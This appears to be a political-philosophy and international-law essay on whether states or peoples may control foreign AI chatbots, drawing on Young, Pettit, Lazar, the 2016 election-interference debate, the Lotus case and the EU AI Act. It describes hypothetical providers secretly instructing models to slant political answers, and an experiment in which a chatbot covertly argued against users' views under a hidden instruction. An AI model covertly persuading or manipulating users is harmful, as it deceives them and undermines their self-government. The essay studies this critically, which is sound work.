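A dominates B when A can interfere with B at will, even if it never does. Two accounts of self-determination start from this idea, and they seem better suited to a company that rarely gives orders.

Young (2005), in *Self-determination as non-domination*, begins with the more common view that a people is self-determining when outsiders leave it alone inside its own jurisdiction. Young thinks this view protects weak peoples poorly. The United States seldom interferes in Mexico's internal affairs, but the two economies are so closely connected and so unequal that American decisions limit what Mexico can do. The view can also shield a government that dominates minorities or women at home.

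Young, who models self-determination on the claims of Indigenous peoples, argues that outsiders should normally not interfere in a people's affairs. But she also argues that peoples whose actions affect one another need shared institutions in which they meet as equals. Anyone who believes a people's decision harms them may claim a right to negotiate about it, and weaker parties should get the resources they need to take part.

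Suppose A brings in 2% of the provider's revenue, while the provider's model handles 40% of A's tax enquiries. The provider could raise its prices or change its rules, and A would probably have to adapt. On the usual view, nothing is wrong with this, because the provider hasn't interfered with any decision of A's government. On Young's view, there is a wrong, and the remedy would be notice of changes, negotiation and a body that both sides accept. A would have obligations too. If it demanded a change that made the model worse for users in a third country, those users could claim a hearing.

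Gwagwa and Townsend, in *Re-imagining Africa’s sovereignty in a digitally interdependent world*, apply this relational idea to Africa, where American and Chinese companies make important decisions from far away. They worry equally about African governments. When Senegal opened a Chinese-built data centre, its president ordered officials to move all government data there from foreign servers. Gwagwa and Townsend argue that the government used the centre to claim sovereignty even though it strengthened China's economic position. They also warn that governments with poor human rights records can use digital sovereignty to dominate their own citizens. Transferring a power from a foreign company to a government ministry therefore doesn't free a people if the ministry uses it in the same way.

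The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination more exactly in *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016). He says one party dominates another in a choice to the extent that it can intentionally interfere with one of the options without the other's permission or control. It can interfere by removing the option, penalizing it, or misrepresenting it through deception or manipulation. Kind masters and benevolent colonial governments still dominate, because good treatment depends on their continuing goodwill.

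The provider has some of this power over its users. It could instruct the model to play down a competitor's product, or an argument against a merger it wants, and users would find this hard to detect. It can dominate them without ever doing this, although competition, journalists and B's courts may deter it and so reduce the domination. The power to cut off access raises a similar worry.

Pettit extends the ideal to whole peoples, so no people should be dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation. A people here is the population that a state rules and claims to speak for, whether or not it shares a culture. *The Domination of States* (2016) traces this concern to Pettit's view that whoever dominates a state also dominates its citizens. His test of a free person is whether they can look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference. If A's finance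 minister drops a tax on the provider because the enquiry service might suffer, A's people fail a version of that test. If the tax office could switch to another model within a week, the minister would have little to fear.

Pettit's definition requires intention, so it wouldn't cover a slant that nobody planned. A model trained mostly on foreign text might describe A's history as foreigners see it without anyone at the provider intending this. Under Young's account, the slant could be a matter for negotiation, because the account covers harmful effects between unequal parties as well as deliberate acts.

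Neither account shows that A's government should be the one to restrain the provider. Independent auditors, B's courts or a treaty body could do it, provided A's people could rely on them. Pettit rules out, however, a remedy that leaves residents exposed to the unchecked will of their own state, which he calls public domination.

### Does a chatbot have power over people who choose to use it?

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) applies these concerns to AI. It defines Automatic Authorities as automated systems that people or organisations use to exercise power over others by largely determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options are. Lazar counts ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases. A search engine chooses which sources to show, while a chatbot also selects and summarises what they contain. When it refuses a request, it removes an option, usually without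 offering an appeal. Providers describe these refusals as safety measures. Lazar accepts that this is partly true but adds that the company is also using the model to govern its users.

Good results alone don't justify power of this kind. Lazar asks what ends it serves, how its holders use it, and who they are. A refusal rule might pass the first test because it prevents harm, but fail the second because users can't learn why the model refused or contest the decision, and the third because the people who wrote it had no authority to do so. The third failure is the one that threatens collective self-determination, because a society's members aren't shaping the shared terms of its life themselves if people without authority are shaping them.

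Lazar's example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when health authorities wanted phone apps that would record close contacts between people. The apps could work properly only through Bluetooth software that Apple and Google controlled. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support the authorities' manual contact tracing. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that public health authorities in liberal democracies should have made that decision.

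But A's residents don't have to use the chatbot. If they dislike the rule about the war of independence, they can close the app and go to a library. Because they can leave, this power over them looks more like a shopkeeper's than a ruler's.

Users' free choice doesn't remove the power on Lazar's definition. Roughly, one party has power over another if it can substantially affect the other, could do otherwise, and is not under someone else's effective control. A doctor whom a patient chooses freely has power in this sense, but the patient's informed consent can authorise what the doctor does. It is therefore better to ask how much a user's decision to open an account authorises.

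A user's consent authorises a lot when the user understands the rules, can leave easily and bears the consequences alone. Someone who asks for holiday ideas and knows that the provider earns commission has little reason to complain. But users can't see the model's standing instructions, and the provider can change them after users come to rely on the service. A small business that has built its software on the API may need months to leave. A taxpayer who contacts A's tax office hasn't chosen the provider.

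Individual consent also can't settle effects that arise only from many people's combined actions. Suppose A's residents are evenly divided over whether schools should teach in A's language or B's, and the way the chatbot presents the question moves 1% of its 3 million users from the first side to the second. Each user got an answer they asked for, and most didn't change their minds, but the 30,000 who switched create a gap of 60,000 between the two sides. Residents who never use the chatbot also have to live with the resulting policy. Lazar likewise argues that someone who has small effects on many people can have little power over any individual but a lot over the group.

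A bestselling novelist could also move 30,000 people, but A has no right to license novelists. Lazar answers that the difference is one of degree, because the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more it matters that authority over it comes from them. A chatbot that residents occasionally use for recipes is closer to the novel, while one that most of them rely on to learn about the law, their health and the news is closer to a public institution. Lazar expects AI assistants to become a general interface to digital information. The threshold is vague, and A would need evidence of how its residents use the service before claiming that the provider had crossed it.

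Even then, Lazar's argument shows only that the provider lacks authority, not that A's government has it. Lazar says that authority over an institution should come from the people it serves, and the people served by a chatbot with users in ten countries are not the population of any one state.

### Who should have a say in the provider's rules?

Democratic theorists have two main answers to who should take part in a decision. One is the all-affected principle, which says that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin defended a version of it in 2007, arguing that people make decisions democratically to protect their interests, and that this reason applies to anyone whose interests are at stake. Since almost any decision might affect almost anyone, he concluded that nearly everybody in the world should ideally have a vote on nearly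 everything.

This principle would give A's users a voice, but they might have little influence. Suppose the provider has 30 million users, 3 million of them in A, and lets them vote on whether the model should discuss A's war of independence. A's users have 10% of the votes. Some theorists would weight votes by how much the decision affects each voter. If votes from A counted five times as much as votes from elsewhere, A's users would have 15 million of 42 million votes, or about 36%. They could outvote the other 27 million users on their own only if their votes counted more than nine times as much. The principle would also give a say to people who don't use the chatbot, such as A's history teachers and the families of veterans on both sides of the war.

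Stilz thinks the principle includes too many people. In an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, four men propose to one woman, and her answer will deeply affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. A vote also may not protect the people affected. If factories in Peru polluted Bolivia and the two countries voted together on what to do, 30 million Peruvians could outvote 10 million Bolivians and keep the factories running. Stilz suggests that a regulatory commission might treat Bolivia more fairly than a vote would if it let both sides present their interests and appeal, even though neither would have a direct vote.

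A similar body for AI services could require the provider to hear A's users and give reasons for its rules, which would resemble the right to a serious hearing that Klabbers finds in the ICJ's opinions. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, regards the central philosophical problem in choosing values for AI as finding fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. Such a body would suit that aim, but a veto for every country would serve it badly. If ten governments could each strike out any answer from a shared model, users everywhere would get only the answers that none of the ten disliked.

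The provider can often avoid this problem by giving the model different instructions in different countries. A could then control the version offered in A without deciding what anyone else may read. But A's claim to that control has to come from an account like Stilz's or Pettit's, because the all-affected principle gives a say to individuals wherever they live and no special standing to a state.

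Under the all-subjected principle, people should have a say in a rule if it governs them, not merely if it affects them. Arash Abizadeh defended a demanding version in 2008. He argued that coercion threatens the autonomy of the people subject to it, so a democratic state must justify it to them and give them a part in the decision. Because border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, he concluded that no state has a right to control its borders unilaterally.

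It isn't obvious that a provider subjects its users to anything in this sense. It can refuse an answer or close an account, but it can't fine or imprison anyone. If only coercion of that kind counts, the principle gives A's users no say in the company's rules. A looser reading would include any institution that sets rules for its participants. Young (1979), in *Self-Determination As Principle of Justice*, argues that people should participate equally in decisions that govern their actions within institutions of special cooperation, and sees no basis for limiting this to political institutions. The provider's employees would have a strong claim under Young's principle, but its users have a weaker one, since people who ask the same model questions are hardly cooperating with one another.

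The all-subjected principle also applies to A's own orders. If A commanded the provider to change the model for everyone, A would use coercive law to decide what people in B and elsewhere could read, and by Abizadeh's reasoning it would owe them a say in the decision. Abizadeh even derives the self-determination of separate democracies from that of a global people. Stilz rejects this, because a worldwide majority could then abolish a small people's self-government, and its members would have no reason to accept the verdict. The two disagree less about an order that covers only the service in A, because most of the people subject to it live there and can vote against the government that made it. The provider has no vote in A but could still ask for a hearing.

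## Where do sovereignty and self-determination give different answers?

State A can often defend the same order on either ground. If the provider made its model tell taxpayers to ignore a new tax, A could complain both that its tax office couldn't do its job and that an outsider had overridden a decision of A's people. The two grounds give different answers when the state's work goes on as usual but an outsider interferes with how people make up their minds. International lawyers faced a case like this after the 2016 US presidential election.

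US intelligence agencies concluded that the Russian government had hacked the Democratic National Committee's emails, leaked them to hurt Hillary Clinton's campaign, and spread false stories on social media. They did not find that it had interfered with the vote count. Most people saw this as an attack on American sovereignty, but lawyers had trouble naming the rule of international law that Russia had broken.

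### The coercion test

The obvious candidate was non-intervention, the rule that forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other may decide freely. Its leading statement comes from the International Court of Justice (1986), in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The Court held that the interference must bear on something each state may decide for itself, such as its political, economic, social and cultural system or its foreign policy. It must also use coercion, which the Court called the "very essence" of prohibited intervention.

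In *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had clearly breached the rule of non-intervention by financing, training and arming the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, in order to coerce that government. The United States had also stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90% and then imposed a trade embargo. The Court dealt with these measures in a few lines and could not regard them as a breach of non-intervention. A state can therefore do another a lot of economic harm without coercing it in the legal sense.

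Influence from a distance fits the test even less well. Ohlin, in *Did Russian Cyber-Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?*, explains that coercion is normally a demand backed by a threat. A chatbot's slanted account of a referendum contains neither. The Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations that Ohlin uses, treats propaganda sent into another country as generally lawful. Ohlin adds that nobody denies Vladimir Putin could have gone on Russian state television and urged Americans to vote for Donald Trump.

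Ohlin also considers a looser idea of coercion from American constitutional law. Congress once threatened to withdraw the states' existing funding for Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, unless they expanded it. Congress had no duty to provide the money, but the funding made up as much as 10% of a state's budget, and in 2012 the Supreme Court held that the threat was compulsion rather than mere pressure. On that reasoning, a provider that threatened to withdraw the model from A's tax office might be coercing A even if the provider was free to leave. The reasoning gives little support to the claim that voters were coerced, because nobody had threatened them. Ohlin concludes that the Russian operation was certainly corrosive but that it's unclear whether it was coercive.

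The Tallinn Manual recognises another wrong, the usurpation of an inherently governmental function, which requires no coercion. Its examples include changing or deleting data in a way that interferes with elections or tax collection. Ohlin thinks this description fits the Russian operation poorly, because the operation mostly released information. The description would cover an attack in which B's agents altered the answers of A's tax office, but not a slanted chatbot that residents use at home. The legal rules built on sovereignty therefore share the main weakness of the argument from governing capacity, since both protect public services much better than private conversations.

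### The people as the injured party

Ohlin's solution is to treat the American people, rather than the American state, as the victim. Sovereignty legally belongs to the state, which kept working, but Russia tried to replace the people's political will with one that suited its own government. Self-determination protects a people's will, and a claim under it does not have to meet the coercion test.

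Most lawyers stop discussing self-determination once a people has a state. Ohlin sees no legal reason for this, since the people's right continues alongside the state's sovereignty. A harder objection to applying that right to election interference is that a people finds out its will through an election, so nobody can say that the result differs from that will. Ohlin replies that lawyers routinely ask what would have happened otherwise, and that without the interference the election would have gone quite differently. This is hard to prove, and the intelligence agencies did not try to estimate the effect on the result. The self-determination claim would be easier to defend if the injury were tampering with the process, regardless of who would have won.

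In a later chapter, *The Promise of Self-Determination*, Ohlin (2020) addresses the objection that too few states have condemned election interference on this ground. The objection is serious for anyone who says the rule already exists, because customary international law comes from what states do and what they believe the law requires.

The international lawyer Tsagourias (2019), in *Electoral Cyber Interference, Self-Determination and The Principle of Non-Intervention in Cyberspace*, argues in effect that lawyers don't have to choose between sovereignty and self-determination. In his view, a government's decisions are free only if the people chose that government freely. Non-intervention should therefore first protect the people and the process by which they form their will, and protect the government only because its authority comes from them.

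Coercion then needs a wider meaning. Tsagourias starts from the textbook *Oppenheim's International Law*, which identifies intervention by a state's loss of control over the matter in question. An outsider can take control by force or threats, or by manipulating people's preferences so that they seem to act freely while choosing what the outsider wants. Tsagourias's example is a campaign of deepfakes (simulated recordings) meant to discredit politicians before an election. To keep ordinary foreign broadcasting lawful, Tsagourias requires that the interference be intended to control the people's choice and reach a certain level of severity. It can be coercive even if its victims don't know about it at the time.

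The two proposals would condemn many of the same operations, but "control" is a strong word for the effect of most propaganda, because a voter who believes a false story has still weighed it and could have rejected it. Tsagourias can answer this objection by limiting the rule to the worst campaigns, but it would then exclude milder ones that Ohlin's approach might reach. Tsagourias also accepts that it is up to states to decide what intervention means online.

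### Why a company is a different case

Both proposals concern what one state owes another. Ohlin assumes that the hackers acted for the Russian state. The rule in the Nicaragua case forbids intervention by states and groups of states, and B's provider is neither.

A could argue that the provider's acts were B's own, but this would be hard to establish. The United States paid, trained and armed the contras, yet the International Court of Justice found too little evidence to attribute their military operations to it, and held it responsible for its own acts, including that support. Similarly, if B subsidised the provider and the provider slanted its answers about A's referendum, the subsidy alone probably wouldn't make the slant an act of B. A would have a stronger case if it could prove that B ordered the slant, or paid for it in order to coerce A.

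Whether an attack counts as an intervention also depends on its target. Hackers attacked Sony in 2014, and Tsagourias denies that this was an intervention against the United States, because Sony was a private company unconnected with the government, the attack concerned no sovereign matter, and nobody was trying to force the government to do anything. By the same reasoning, a foreign attack on the chatbot accounts of A's residents would not automatically count as an intervention against A.

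A can still regulate what happens on its own territory without showing that anybody has broken international law. It could, for example, forbid every company, foreign or local, to run undisclosed political persuasion in the month before a vote. In Hohfeld's terms, A's liberty to make that law doesn't depend on having a claim against B. A breach by B would also give A a right to demand that B stop and perhaps to take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful. A can borrow the election debate's account of the injury, which depends partly on how a chatbot can affect people's opinions.

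### How far can a chatbot move opinion?

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for everyday use and randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. After about four weeks of normal use, one group's chatbot ran for eight weeks with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups kept the unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

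| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for paying $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so 0.034 of one is tiny. The 1-point shift is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

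One reason for the weak result is that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and four in ten people in that group never encountered its arguments. But rarity can't fully explain the result, because participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, yet didn't change their minds any more. The covert remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Even so, the covert group was slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

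A determined provider might have a larger effect, because it could train the model itself to persuade, while Velez and colleagues used only a restrained hidden instruction. But they chose an issue on which people change their minds fairly easily, and they expect smaller effects in a heated election. They also measured the effect of the open conversation just after it ended. In a side experiment about social media, an effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations in three weeks, so the 21-point effect would probably shrink too.

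If A's 3 million users responded like the participants, a covert campaign would move about 30,000 of them on balance, with a confidence interval from 48,000 in the wrong direction to 111,000 in the intended one. Open conversations with one user in 20 would move about as many (21% of 150,000, or 31,500). Lawyers find secret manipulation much easier to condemn than open argument, but open argument had by far the larger effect here. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more reliably than championship debaters did, mainly by producing more information more quickly. Nobody would say that a debater violates an audience's self-determination by winning it over.

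A shift of 1 point could decide a close referendum, but it is far from control over a people's choice. Tsagourias's test would therefore cover this kind of covert persuasion only if it were much more effective or much more widespread. Ohlin's approach might already cover it, provided the injury is the secret tampering itself and not a changed result.

Foreignness doesn't seem to make a chatbot more or less convincing. In an experiment reported in *The persuasive power of large language models…* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 American adults debated with a chatbot that the researchers described as either American or Chinese, though it was the same OpenAI model in both cases. Participants trusted the "Chinese" one less beforehand, at least in the way people trust a person, but it changed their opinions about as much. Liu and colleagues conclude that labels showing where a chatbot comes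 from may protect people poorly. A's people therefore have to object to a foreign chatbot on the ground that its provider has no standing in the decision it is trying to influence, rather than on the ground that the chatbot has special persuasive powers.

### Six cases that separate the grounds

In the hypothetical cases below, "sovereignty" means a state's legal authority together with the moral defence of that authority, the argument from governing capacity. The provider is in B unless otherwise stated.

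| Case | What sovereignty supports | What self-determination supports | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's unelected government blocks a chatbot that its people want | The block, at least in law | Probably the people against the government | Who holds the right |
| An Indigenous people objects to a chatbot that A permits | A's decision to permit it | The people's control over its own heritage and data | Who holds the right |
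| A's government gives up control by treaty | Keeping the promise | Reopening it, in some circumstances | Who holds the right |
| The users are a diaspora from A, living in C | Very little control by A | A limited interest of A's people, mainly in their own elections | Territory |
| The servers stand in A but serve only people in C | A's control over the machines | A say for A's people over local effects, and for C's people over the answers | Territory |
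| The chatbot shapes debate in A but touches no state function | Little beyond general laws | Protection against secret steering | What counts as an injury |

### Who holds the right

Suppose a group of generals seizes power in A and blocks the chatbot, although most residents want to keep it. In law, the block is still an act of the state of A. Responding to the US Congress's accusation that Nicaragua's government was moving towards a totalitarian dictatorship, the International Court of Justice said that a state doesn't break customary law by adopting a particular doctrine. It also held that a request from a country's opposition does not make outside intervention lawful. Residents' requests therefore wouldn't entitle B to force A to restore the service. The argument from governing capacity, by contrast, supports the block only if it helps the generals do something a government should do,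 such as protect people from fraud.

Self-determination belongs to A's people, so the generals can't claim it just by speaking in A's name. According to Ohlin, one advantage of self-determination over sovereignty is that it can distinguish interference in a real democratic election from interference in a dictatorship. But 70% of residents liking a chatbot is not a collective decision to keep it, and an elected parliament might have good reasons to ban a popular product. The objection to the generals' decision is that residents can neither take part in it nor reverse it. The people's right doesn't pass to the provider either, which can't claim to act for them just because they enjoy its product. If B's government helped residents get round the block, it might be supporting their right, or it might be using them to weaken a rival. Tsagourias treats it as unsettled whether a cyber campaign to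 overthrow a dictatorship could be lawful.

In another case the government permits a service and a people within the state objects. Suppose researchers from B recorded the elders of an Indigenous people in A's north during the 1970s. The provider later trained its model on the recordings, and the chatbot now retells stories that only initiated members should hear. A's government sees no problem with the service, and as a matter of sovereignty its permission settles the dispute unless A's own law gives the people a remedy. If the people's council ran schools, the argument from governing capacity would support giving it some control over the software its teachers used, but not over the retelling of the stories.

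Self-determination fits the complaint much better. The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises these peoples' right to self-determination and to control of their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. It also requires governments to consult them in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty argue that a people should likewise govern the collection and use of data about its members, lands and knowledge, even when an archive or company holds the data in another country. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, include "authority to control" alongside collective benefit, responsibility and ethics.

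On this view, the people could insist that the provider stop the chatbot from telling the stories, leave the recordings out of future training, or negotiate terms for using them. The people's claim covers the recordings and what the model does with them, so it gives no reason to stop other residents of A from asking the chatbot about their taxes. Members of the people may also disagree. The elders might want everything removed, while younger members in the capital want a chatbot that can speak their language. Only the people's own institutions can settle that disagreement without an outsider choosing for them.

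The people would still have trouble enforcing its claim. The declaration is not a treaty, and it mostly sets out what states should do. A company in B could ignore a letter from the council, so in practice the council would probably have to persuade A's government to act for it. A has most of the legal power to protect the people's right, but its interests may differ from the people's.

A government can also give away its legal power. Suppose A promises B in a treaty that it will not restrict B's AI services for 20 years. The International Court of Justice saw nothing to stop a state from binding itself by agreement on a domestic matter, even one as basic as free elections, because accepting such a limit is itself a use of sovereignty. If A then blocked the chatbot, it would break the treaty. The argument from governing capacity gives A a reason to insist on exceptions before signing, since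 it will still have duties to taxpayers during those 20 years.

If the right belongs to the people, the government may have promised something that wasn't its to give. If self-determination is *jus cogens*, as one judge argued in the Chagos case, the promise might not bind A. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a game-theory paper about Greenland, applies the same idea to territory, arguing that Denmark and the United States could not lawfully settle the island's future against the wishes of its people. Restricting A's power over chatbots is very different from transferring a territory, and few lawyers would consider an ordinary trade agreement invalid just because it limits a government's power. If A's parliament debated the treaty, approved it and can leave with a year's notice, signing it was an exercise of self-determination. The objection is stronger if the generals signed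 it, if A can never leave, or if it stops A from dealing with secret persuasion in its elections.

B might have obtained A's signature by hinting that the tax office would otherwise lose its model. If coercion requires a threat to do something unlawful, and B had no duty to supply A, this was only hard bargaining. The Supreme Court's reasoning about Medicaid suggests that it was coercion, because an office that relies on the model for 40% of its enquiries may have no realistic chance to refuse.

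### Whether territory matters

Suppose 500,000 citizens of A live in C, where they use B's chatbot to follow the news from home. C is now the user state, and A can't give orders to C's internet providers. A has few public tasks abroad, but it does issue passports and send out ballots. If the chatbot gave emigrants the wrong voting date, the argument from governing capacity would give A a reason to ask for a correction, but almost no reason to supervise what the chatbot told them about A's history.

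A people can extend beyond the border where its state's police powers end. On Margalit and Raz's account, emigrants may keep the culture that shaped them and pass it on to their children. On Stilz's account, emigrants belong to the self-governing group if they keep taking part in its institutions, so emigrants who vote would belong, but grandchildren who have never voted would not. The political scientist James Rosenau, whom Tsagourias quotes, similarly thought that people would tend to regard an effort to change the behaviour of a foreign country's voters as intervention, but not an equally large effort aimed at tourists there. By that standard, secretly steering A's voters in C affects A's self-government more than steering tourists in A does.

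This gives A's people an interest in how the chatbot treats their elections, wherever the voters live. It doesn't let A's government control the service in C, whose people have a right to govern themselves. Many emigrants may also have left to escape A's government. If that government asked the provider to silence its critics in C for the sake of national unity, the emigrants could answer that they belong to the people it claims to be protecting.

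Suppose the data centre is in A, but the service is open only to users in C. A's legal authority over the data centre is about as strong as it can be. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice based a coastal state's power to regulate access to its ports on its sovereignty, even though the ships in them may be foreign. A data centre is an easier case because it stays in A's territory. A can inspect the wiring, tax the profits and, if the data centre uses 4% of A's electricity, limit its consumption on winter evenings. The argument from governing capacity supports all of these powers, but it gives A no reason to decide what the chatbot tells people in C about their own schools.

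Under self-determination, A's people and C's people have different claims. A's people can object to the noise, the water use or the loss of farmland, because these affect their lives. C's people are affected by the content of the system's answers but have no authority over the building. C would have to ask A for help, and A might be obliged to give it. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. If B's government were using the machines to coerce C, A could not justify inaction merely by saying that its own residents had not complained.

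### What counts as an injury

In the last case, the provider does not interfere with A's public services. The tax office works, the schools are open and officials count every ballot correctly. But suppose the provider would rather not support A's language, and secretly instructs its model to tell parents that schooling in that language will harm their children's careers.

A could argue that the chatbot interferes with its capacity to govern, because holding elections is a public task, but this argument supports little beyond general laws against deception. Running an election is different from forming the opinions that people bring to it, which is why the lawyers who discussed the 2016 US election treated vote tampering as an easy case and leaked emails as a hard one. If everything that influences voters counted as part of running the election, newspapers would count too.

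Under self-determination, A's people are injured even though nothing has stopped working, because an outsider is secretly steering a decision that belongs to them. The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that the effect would usually be small, so the provider's conduct supports modest remedies better than it supports closing a service that 3 million people use. Velez and colleagues also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so outside auditors could look for it by repeating the same questions over time. A could require the provider to disclose any instruction to favour one side of a political question, and leave the testing to a body that A's ministers don't control, because the ministers have their own views about the schools.

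If the provider openly stated its preference for B's language, it might change more minds, but parents would know its interest and could discount what the chatbot told them. The injury to self-determination would be much less serious. It would also be less serious, or at least different, if nobody had instructed the model and its slant came from foreign text. For Tsagourias, intervention requires an intention to control the people's choice, so an accidental slant could not qualify as intervention even if a state had built the model. Under Young's account, the slant would still be a matter for negotiation.

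## How far may a state's law reach a provider with no presence in the country?

Suppose A's parliament passes such a disclosure rule, requiring every provider whose chatbot people use in A to publish any instruction to favour one side of a political question. B's provider has no office, staff or servers in A. It replies that it works in B, obeys B's law and never agreed to A's. International law gives A much wider jurisdiction to prescribe such a rule than to enforce it.

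### The accepted bases for making rules

No general treaty covers jurisdiction, so the law comes from what states do and accept. *International jurisdiction law* (Ryngaert) identifies five principles that states rely on to apply their laws: territory, the nationality of the person who acts, the nationality of the victim, protection of the state, and universality, which lets any state prosecute a few crimes such as genocide. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020) also lists the effects principle, which Ryngaert treats as a stretched version of territory. Universality has little to do with chatbots, but the others might apply to B's provider.

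| Basis | What a state may regulate | B's chatbot | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Conduct wholly or partly on its territory | A may regulate the answers that reach its residents | How much has to happen in A |
| Effects | Foreign conduct with substantial effects at home | A may regulate a price-fixing deal between providers in B | States disagree about what it covers |
| Nationality of the actor | What its citizens and companies do abroad | B may regulate its provider wherever the users live | Gives A no claim |
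| Nationality of the victim | Some conduct abroad that injures its citizens | A might prosecute a serious crime against its emigrants in C | Controversial outside serious crimes |
| Protection of the state | Foreign threats to its essential interests, such as forged passports | A might prosecute people who use the chatbot to plan a coup | Unclear conditions |

A state's best claim to regulate a foreign provider is based on territory. When a crime begins in one state and ends in another, both usually treat it as committed on their territory. Therefore, if a provider decides in one state to slant its model and residents of another receive the slanted answers, the first state can regulate the decision and the second can regulate the answers.

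The effects principle reaches further and is harder to limit. Under the American Law Institute's summary of the law, quoted in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a state has jurisdiction over conduct that has "a substantial effect" within its territory. But the size of the effect is a poor guide to a state's authority, as it was with B's interest rates. If B's largest carmaker stopped buying parts from A, thousands of people in A might lose their jobs, but few lawyers would say that A could order the carmaker to keep buying.

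None of these bases mentions a people's right to self-determination. A's people normally have to rely on their state's law, and that law needs one of the usual connections. Secretly steering a referendum might fall under the protective principle as a threat to A's essential interests, though Kamminga warns that states have never properly defined when that principle applies. Ryngaert says the list of principles isn't closed, so states could come to accept a basis for protecting elections.

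### The Lotus judgment

On 2 August 1926, the French steamer Lotus hit a Turkish ship, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a Turkish court sentenced him to 80 days in prison. France argued that Turkey could try a foreigner for something he did on a French ship only if a rule of international law entitled it to. Turkey argued that it could try him because no rule forbade it.

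In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey. It held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed, and that states have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to acts abroad, limited only by specific prohibitions. On this view, A could apply its disclosure law to B's provider unless the provider could identify a rule that forbids it.

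The judges were evenly divided, and the president's casting vote decided the case. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* objected to the Court's view that international law permits everything it doesn't prohibit. Loder thought the independence of states implied that one state's criminal law can't bind foreigners in another state, apart from narrow exceptions such as offences against a state's security or credit.

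States have since acted more in line with Loder's approach. Ryngaert says they tend to follow a 1935 Harvard research project, under which a state needs a recognised basis to regulate conduct abroad. Kamminga likewise thinks practice requires a "sufficient connection" between the state and the foreign event. The dispute makes little difference for a chatbot with 3 million users in A, because A has a connection on either view. It would matter if A tried to regulate a model that nobody in A used, on the ground that B might one day export it.

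The Court also gave a narrower reason, which applies better to chatbots. The collision took effect on a Turkish ship, which counted as Turkish territory, so Turkey could treat the offence as committed in Turkey. Loder called this a legal fiction, acceptable only when the act and its effect are directly linked, as when someone fires across a frontier or posts a bomb to a victim abroad. In those cases the culprit intends to do harm in the other country.

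A chatbot's answer is like the parcel in that the provider sends it to a particular person, usually knowing roughly where that person is. But a provider whose model misstates the rule on home offices doesn't intend any harm in A. If the provider secretly instructs the model to turn parents against A's language, it intends an effect there, and even Loder's stricter test would probably give A jurisdiction.

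### Enforcement abroad

The Lotus judgment is uncontroversial on enforcement. Unless custom or a treaty allows it, a state may not "exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory. The Court gave the example that when a ship collides with a foreign vessel, a nearby warship from the first ship's country may not send an officer aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence. Turkey could arrest Demons because the Lotus sailed on to Constantinople, but B's provider never has to enter the territory of the state that wants to regulate it.

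The rule protects B's people as well as its government. If A's police could search a data centre in B, people there would be subject to officers they could not vote out or easily take to court. B can remove this objection by consenting, either in a treaty or for a single case, because the search would then rest partly on B's own authority. B can also carry out the search itself at A's request.

Foreign courts generally refuse to collect a state's regulatory fines unless a treaty requires it. Ryngaert notes that the strict territorial limit on enforcement has recently come under pressure online. If state A sends a police officer to a provider's door in state B, it is clearly enforcing its law in B. It is less clear whether A does so when it emails the provider an order and threatens a fine for ignoring it.

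### The EU's rules for providers abroad

The EU is not a state, so when it regulates a provider in the United States or China, it uses authority that its members pooled by treaty and relies on the provider's link to their combined territory. The members also kept some authority for themselves, including their powers over national security, which Article 2 of the EU's AI Act leaves untouched.

Pooling fits easily with the argument from governing capacity, because states that give a task to a common institution have reason to give it the powers the task requires. The argument from self-determination supports pooling only if the peoples of the member states have authorised the institution and can still change it. Critics of the EU have long doubted that these peoples have enough control over it.

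Article 2 of the AI Act reaches foreign companies in two ways. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the article's wording after this July's changes. The first rule covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model or an AI system (a product built with a model, such as a chatbot) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The second covers providers and professional users of AI systems outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. This second rule doesn't extend to companies that supply only a model.

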